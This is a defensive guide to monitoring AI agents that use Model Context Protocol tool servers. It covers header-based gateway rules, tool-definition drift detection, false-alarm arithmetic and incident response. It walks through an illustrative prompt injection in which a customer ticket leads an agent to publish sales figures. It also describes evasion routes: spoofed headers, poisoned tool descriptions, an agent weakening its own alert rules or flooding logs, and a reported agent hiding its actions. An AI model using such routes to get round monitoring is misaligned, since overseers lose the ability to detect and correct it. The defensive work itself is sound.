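Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires every HTTP request to include its method in the `Mcp-Method` header, and every tool call to include the tool's name in `Mcp-Name`. A gateway can now count calls to `add_comment` or block `edit_alert_rule` without reading the request body. Körbächer reports in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (2026) that companies rarely wrote such rules before because inspecting the body was expensive and fragile.

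The HTTP headers don't contain enough information for an audit record. They show which tool the agent called, but not the arguments, except for any that the server's owner has marked for copying into a header. A gateway that logs only headers would record a call to `add_comment` without the comment. Local servers that communicate through a pipe have no headers.

A dishonest client could name a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body. The server must compare the two and reject a mismatch with error −32020. Older versions of the protocol have no such rule, and Körbächer warns that a client on the November 2025 version could use unchecked headers to get past a gateway's rules. A gateway that relies on the headers should therefore also reject requests that declare an older version or none.

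A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. If a new tool definition requires an extra header, a client with an old tool list won't send it. The specification recommends that the client fetch the list again and retry. Several such errors from one server could therefore be an early sign of drift.

The Model Context Protocol release announcement says gateways can "authorize on" the headers, but the underlying proposal forbids treating header values as trusted input for security decisions. A company can reconcile the two by using headers only to block or limit calls. The tool server must still check whether the caller is allowed to take the action specified in the request body.

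### The end of protocol-level logging

The new version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecates its logging feature, which lets a tool server send log messages to the client. The MCP proposal argues that existing logging systems do this better and that the feature isn't worth the work it creates for every developer. It recommends OpenTelemetry, or standard error output for local servers.

Logging in the Model Context Protocol is deprecated but still works, and the maintainers can remove it no earlier than the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, according to the protocol's list of deprecated features. The version planned for March 2027 should still have it. But under the new rules, a server must not send log messages for a request unless the client has set a log level in that request, so a company that collects these messages could lose them when it upgrades its clients,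 without seeing an error.

A server's own reports were never a reliable audit record, because the server's owner decides what to include and a malicious owner could leave out the harmful part. OpenTelemetry has the same weakness, and its data goes wherever the server's owner sends it. The operator's company can collect telemetry from its own two servers, but it gets none from the page-audit server unless the outside company shares it.

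OpenTelemetry also has standard field names for MCP data, such as `mcp.method.name`. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry still marked them as in development, so a company that builds alerts on them may have to revise those alerts.

### Warning signals and their harmless causes

Most of the signals that accompany an attack also occur in normal work:

| Signal | Likely harmless cause | What would make it more worrying |
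|---|---|---|
| Drift in a tool definition | The developer improved the wording | No known release contains the new definition |
| A new tool | A routine update, or an administrator widened the user's rights | The tool can publish or delete something |
| A changed server version or address | An upgrade or a move to another host | The publisher hasn't announced the new address |
| A first-seen destination | The operator wants to audit a new page | The address came from a ticket |
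| A secret in the arguments | The tool needs a token, or an ordinary code looks like a key | The secret belongs to a different server |
| A write soon after reading outsiders' text | The agent is answering a customer | The write contains data the task didn't require |
| Unusual volume | An outage, or retries after broken connections | The calls cover many unrelated customers |
| A change to alerts or logging | Someone is adjusting a noisy threshold | The change affects the monitoring of the agent itself |

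A write made after the agent reads outside text is the most direct sign of indirect prompt injection, but alerting on every such write would flag much of the ticket server's useful work. A better rule would search the log for the lethal trifecta, a sequence in which the agent reads a customer's text, queries internal data and then writes something customers can see. That rule wouldn't catch a ticket that leads the agent to raise an alert threshold, so changes to alerts need their own rule. These changes are probably rare enough for someone to review every one.

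Volume limits help mainly against bulk theft and runaway agents. Microsoft's draft allows an agent 100 calls in five minutes by default. Reading a ticket, querying a metric and posting a comment can take only three calls, well below that limit.

### Published detection rules

trackr.live publishes a drift rule for Splunk, a program for searching logs. Each time a client fetches a tool list, a gateway records the hashes of every tool's description and input schema. The rule compares the description's hash with the approved one and raises an alert if they differ.

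The rule doesn't compare the schema hashes that the gateway records, so it would miss the added header field in the `page_token` example. It also ignores tools without an approved hash, so the new `share_audit` tool wouldn't trigger an alert. A company that adopts the rule should compare both hashes and add an alert for unknown tools.

trackr.live expects only a handful of tool-list events in each agent session. But a client that often refreshes its list could fetch the same changed definition dozens of times a day, so the rule should raise one alert for each new hash rather than one for each fetch. trackr.live also recommends switching it off for servers still under development, because their constant changes teach staff to ignore the alerts.

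The gateway can monitor only servers that clients reach over the network. For a local server, trackr.live suggests security software that tracks which programs start on the laptop, together with a list of approved servers. Neither reveals a changed tool description, so the client would have to log it.

As a weaker signal, trackr.live proposes an alert when a server unexpectedly announces that its tool list has changed. An attacker can avoid triggering this alert by not sending the announcement.

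Microsoft's draft gives conflicting ratings to the same change. Its scanner rates any new description as critical, while its drift detector lists description updates under "info", the lowest of three levels. The lower rating makes sense for checking whether existing calls will still work, but it is too low for security because a poisoned description can redirect other tools without breaking anything. A company that uses both components has to decide which rating determines the response.

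Other detectors examine the content of tool definitions. In *MCP Tools*, an article from Elastic Security Labs, Beretta, Carlock and Pease asked a language model to mark any of a server's tools that looked malicious. It cleared a plain addition tool and flagged, among others, a quotation tool whose description told the agent to skim a fee from payments. The researchers call this a demo, not a production-ready method. The checking model also has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

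The scanner in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, one of the few detectors here with measured results, caught 44% of the attack scenarios and flagged 7.2% of the harmless descriptions. Consistent with these results, trackr.live advises using suspicious wording only to raise the priority of a drift alert, because a rule based on wording alone would raise too many false alarms.

### Why most alerts can be false

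Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms if harmful changes are rare. The following example uses assumed numbers because nobody knows the true rate of harmful changes.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 definition changes is harmful. A detector catches 95% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 changes, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless:

- Real alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95
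- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998
- Share of alerts that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

About 21 of every 22 alerts are therefore false. The detector is still useful, because a plain hash comparison would flag all 100,000 changes, of which only 0.1% are harmful. The share of real alerts depends heavily on how common harmful changes are:

| Harmful changes | Share of alerts that are real |
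|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

If 1 in 1,000 changes were harmful, only about 0.6% of alerts from Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner would flag a harmful change, given its measured rates. This figure is rough because they tested whole definitions rather than changes.

Whether a company can manage when only 4.5% of alerts are real depends on how many alerts it gets. A company with 200 tools, each with a definition that changes once a month, has 2,400 changes a year. The detector in the illustration would raise about 50 alerts a year, or one a week, and two or three of the 50 would be real. Someone could examine each alert properly. A company with a hundred times as many tools would get about 14 alerts a day, and staff might start dismissing them unread.

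### Matching changes to known releases

A company can reduce urgent alerts by checking whether a changed tool definition belongs to a known release. trackr.live suggests sending a change to an ordinary approval queue if the server's version number also changed. If the description changed but the version didn't, someone should look at it immediately.

To continue the illustration, suppose 90% of the false alarms match a known release, and so do 20% of the harmful changes that the detector caught:

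| | Urgent alerts | Approval queue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 76 | 19 |
| Harmless changes | 200 | 1,798 |
| Share that is harmful | About 28% | About 1% |

Urgent alerts have fallen from 2,093 to 276, and more than a quarter of them are now real. But 19 harmful changes are in the queue, where reviewers expect routine updates. The client must therefore block the changed tools until someone approves them. Otherwise, those 19 changes will have more time to do harm than if they had triggered urgent alerts.

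The match is weak if it relies on the version number the server reports. An attacker who changes the description can also raise that number. The number may also stay the same when it should change, as with postmark-mcp. It is more reliable to get the release from the publisher, run it in an isolated environment and compare its tool definitions with those the client received. That isn't possible for the page-audit server, because its owner doesn't distribute the program.

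Even an exact match shows only that the publisher released the change. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the poisoned description arrived in a published update, so it would have gone to the queue. So would an update from an attacker who had taken over the publisher's account. If only the code changes, there is no drift to match.

### A suspicious comment in the logs

Suppose the operator still has her original set-up, and an outsider files a complaint about the checkout that contains instructions for her agent. The company's rule for public writes after outside text raises an alert at 09:03. An investigator finds these entries, which from 09:02:10 on share one trace identifier:

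| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:40:00 | Ticket system | A customer files ticket 4812 through the web form |
| 09:02:10 | Client | The operator asks whether last night's checkout errors need a ticket |
| 09:02:14 | Ticket server | `read_ticket` returns ticket 4812 |
| 09:02:21 | Dashboard server | `query_metrics` returns 720 hours of sales figures |
| 09:02:29 | Client | `add_comment` is covered by a saved approval, no prompt shown |
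| 09:02:30 | Ticket server | `add_comment` sends a public comment for ticket 4812 |
| 09:02:31 | Ticket system | The service account posts the comment, and the customer gets an email |

The first mismatch is the agent's query, which retrieved 30 days of sales when the operator had asked about one night's errors. The client's record shows that nobody reviewed the comment, because the operator had approved `add_comment` weeks earlier.

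The fingerprints of all her tools match the approved ones, so no definition has changed since approval. A definition could still have been harmful from the start, so the investigator reads the full descriptions, including that of `audit_page`, which the agent never called. They contain nothing about comments or sales, but the ticket contains a request for exactly the figures that the agent posted.

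This is strong evidence that the ticket caused the comment, though the logs show only the order of events. The investigator could test this by repeating the conversation with dummy tools, several times with the ticket's instructions and several times without. Asking the agent for its reasons would add little, as the Replit case showed.

With only the ticket system's log, the investigator would have seen the complaint and a comment from a shared account, and might have taken the incident for an employee's mistake.

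### Why the agent must not control its own monitoring

If `edit_alert_rule` can change the rule for public comments, the outsider could have used the ticket to tell the agent to weaken that rule first, and nobody would have received the alert at 09:03. An agent can also hide its actions without instructions from an attacker, as one did in AISI's exercise.

The alerts that cover the agent need to be managed through an account that none of its tool servers can use. In Grafana, the company could keep these alerts in a folder that the agent's service account can't write to. The people who receive the alerts should also be notified whenever someone changes or silences one.

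Logs should also be stored where the agent can't change them. A log file on the operator's laptop offers little protection if her agent can run commands under her account. The client should send each entry immediately to a system that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender edit or delete old ones. That system should raise an alert if entries stop while the agent is still making calls.

An agent may also be able to erase the record of its calls by making more of them. One server design in Microsoft's draft keeps only the latest 1,000 calls by default, so an agent making 100 calls every five minutes could replace the whole history in 50 minutes. The draft's gateway can forward its entries to another system as they occur, but a company has to set this up.

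The same caution applies to an AI agent that helps sort alerts, because it has to read the attacker's text and could be misled, as the agent in Tenet Security's Cloudflare test was. A sorting agent can summarize alerts, but it shouldn't be able to close them or change the systems involved.

### What to do after an alert

Most alerts don't justify a full response. If a definition has changed and the model hasn't received it, the company can block the tool and review the change. If the agent has already done something suspicious, as with ticket 4812, the response should go in this order:

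1. **Stop the agent.** The person on duty ends the conversation without deleting it and switches off any automatic triggers. Over HTTP, closing the connection for a call cancels it, but the server is only advised to stop work as soon as practical, and it may already have finished. A block at the gateway prevents new calls to remote servers if the agent starts again.

2. **Revoke credentials.** The company cancels the tokens that the operator's client uses. If the evidence suggests a stolen service-account token or a compromised server, it replaces that account's credentials too, which interrupts every colleague who shares the server. Revocation may take a moment to work. Körbächer points out that a server that remembers successful token checks for 60 seconds can accept a revoked token for up to 60 seconds. The investigator should look for calls in that period.

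3. **Preserve the records.** Someone copies the conversation, the tool definitions, the client's configuration and the relevant logs to a place the agent's accounts can't write to. The copy should include the ticket as it was when the agent read it, because its author may be able to edit it.

4. **Check the target systems.** The investigator looks in the ticket and monitoring systems for everything the affected accounts changed after ticket 4812 arrived. Other agents may have read the same ticket, so the search has to include them. The agent's own summary doesn't count as a check.

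5. **Reverse the changes.** A person makes the corrections from their own account, beginning with any altered alerts or logging so that the monitoring works during the rest of the repair. Deleting the comment doesn't recall the email, so the company has to treat the sales figures as disclosed and decide whom to inform.

6. **Approve afresh.** The operator clears her saved approvals and reviews each tool's full definition and permissions before reconnecting it. If a poisoned definition caused the incident, the company also has to clear it from shared caches. Körbächer warns that such a definition can otherwise keep reaching every client until its freshness time runs out.

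In the case of ticket 4812, none of the six tools had changed, so approving them again would make the same attack possible. The company has to keep the ticket away from the agent and either remove `add_comment` or require confirmation for every public comment. Otherwise, another complaint with similar instructions could repeat the attack and produce the same seven log entries.
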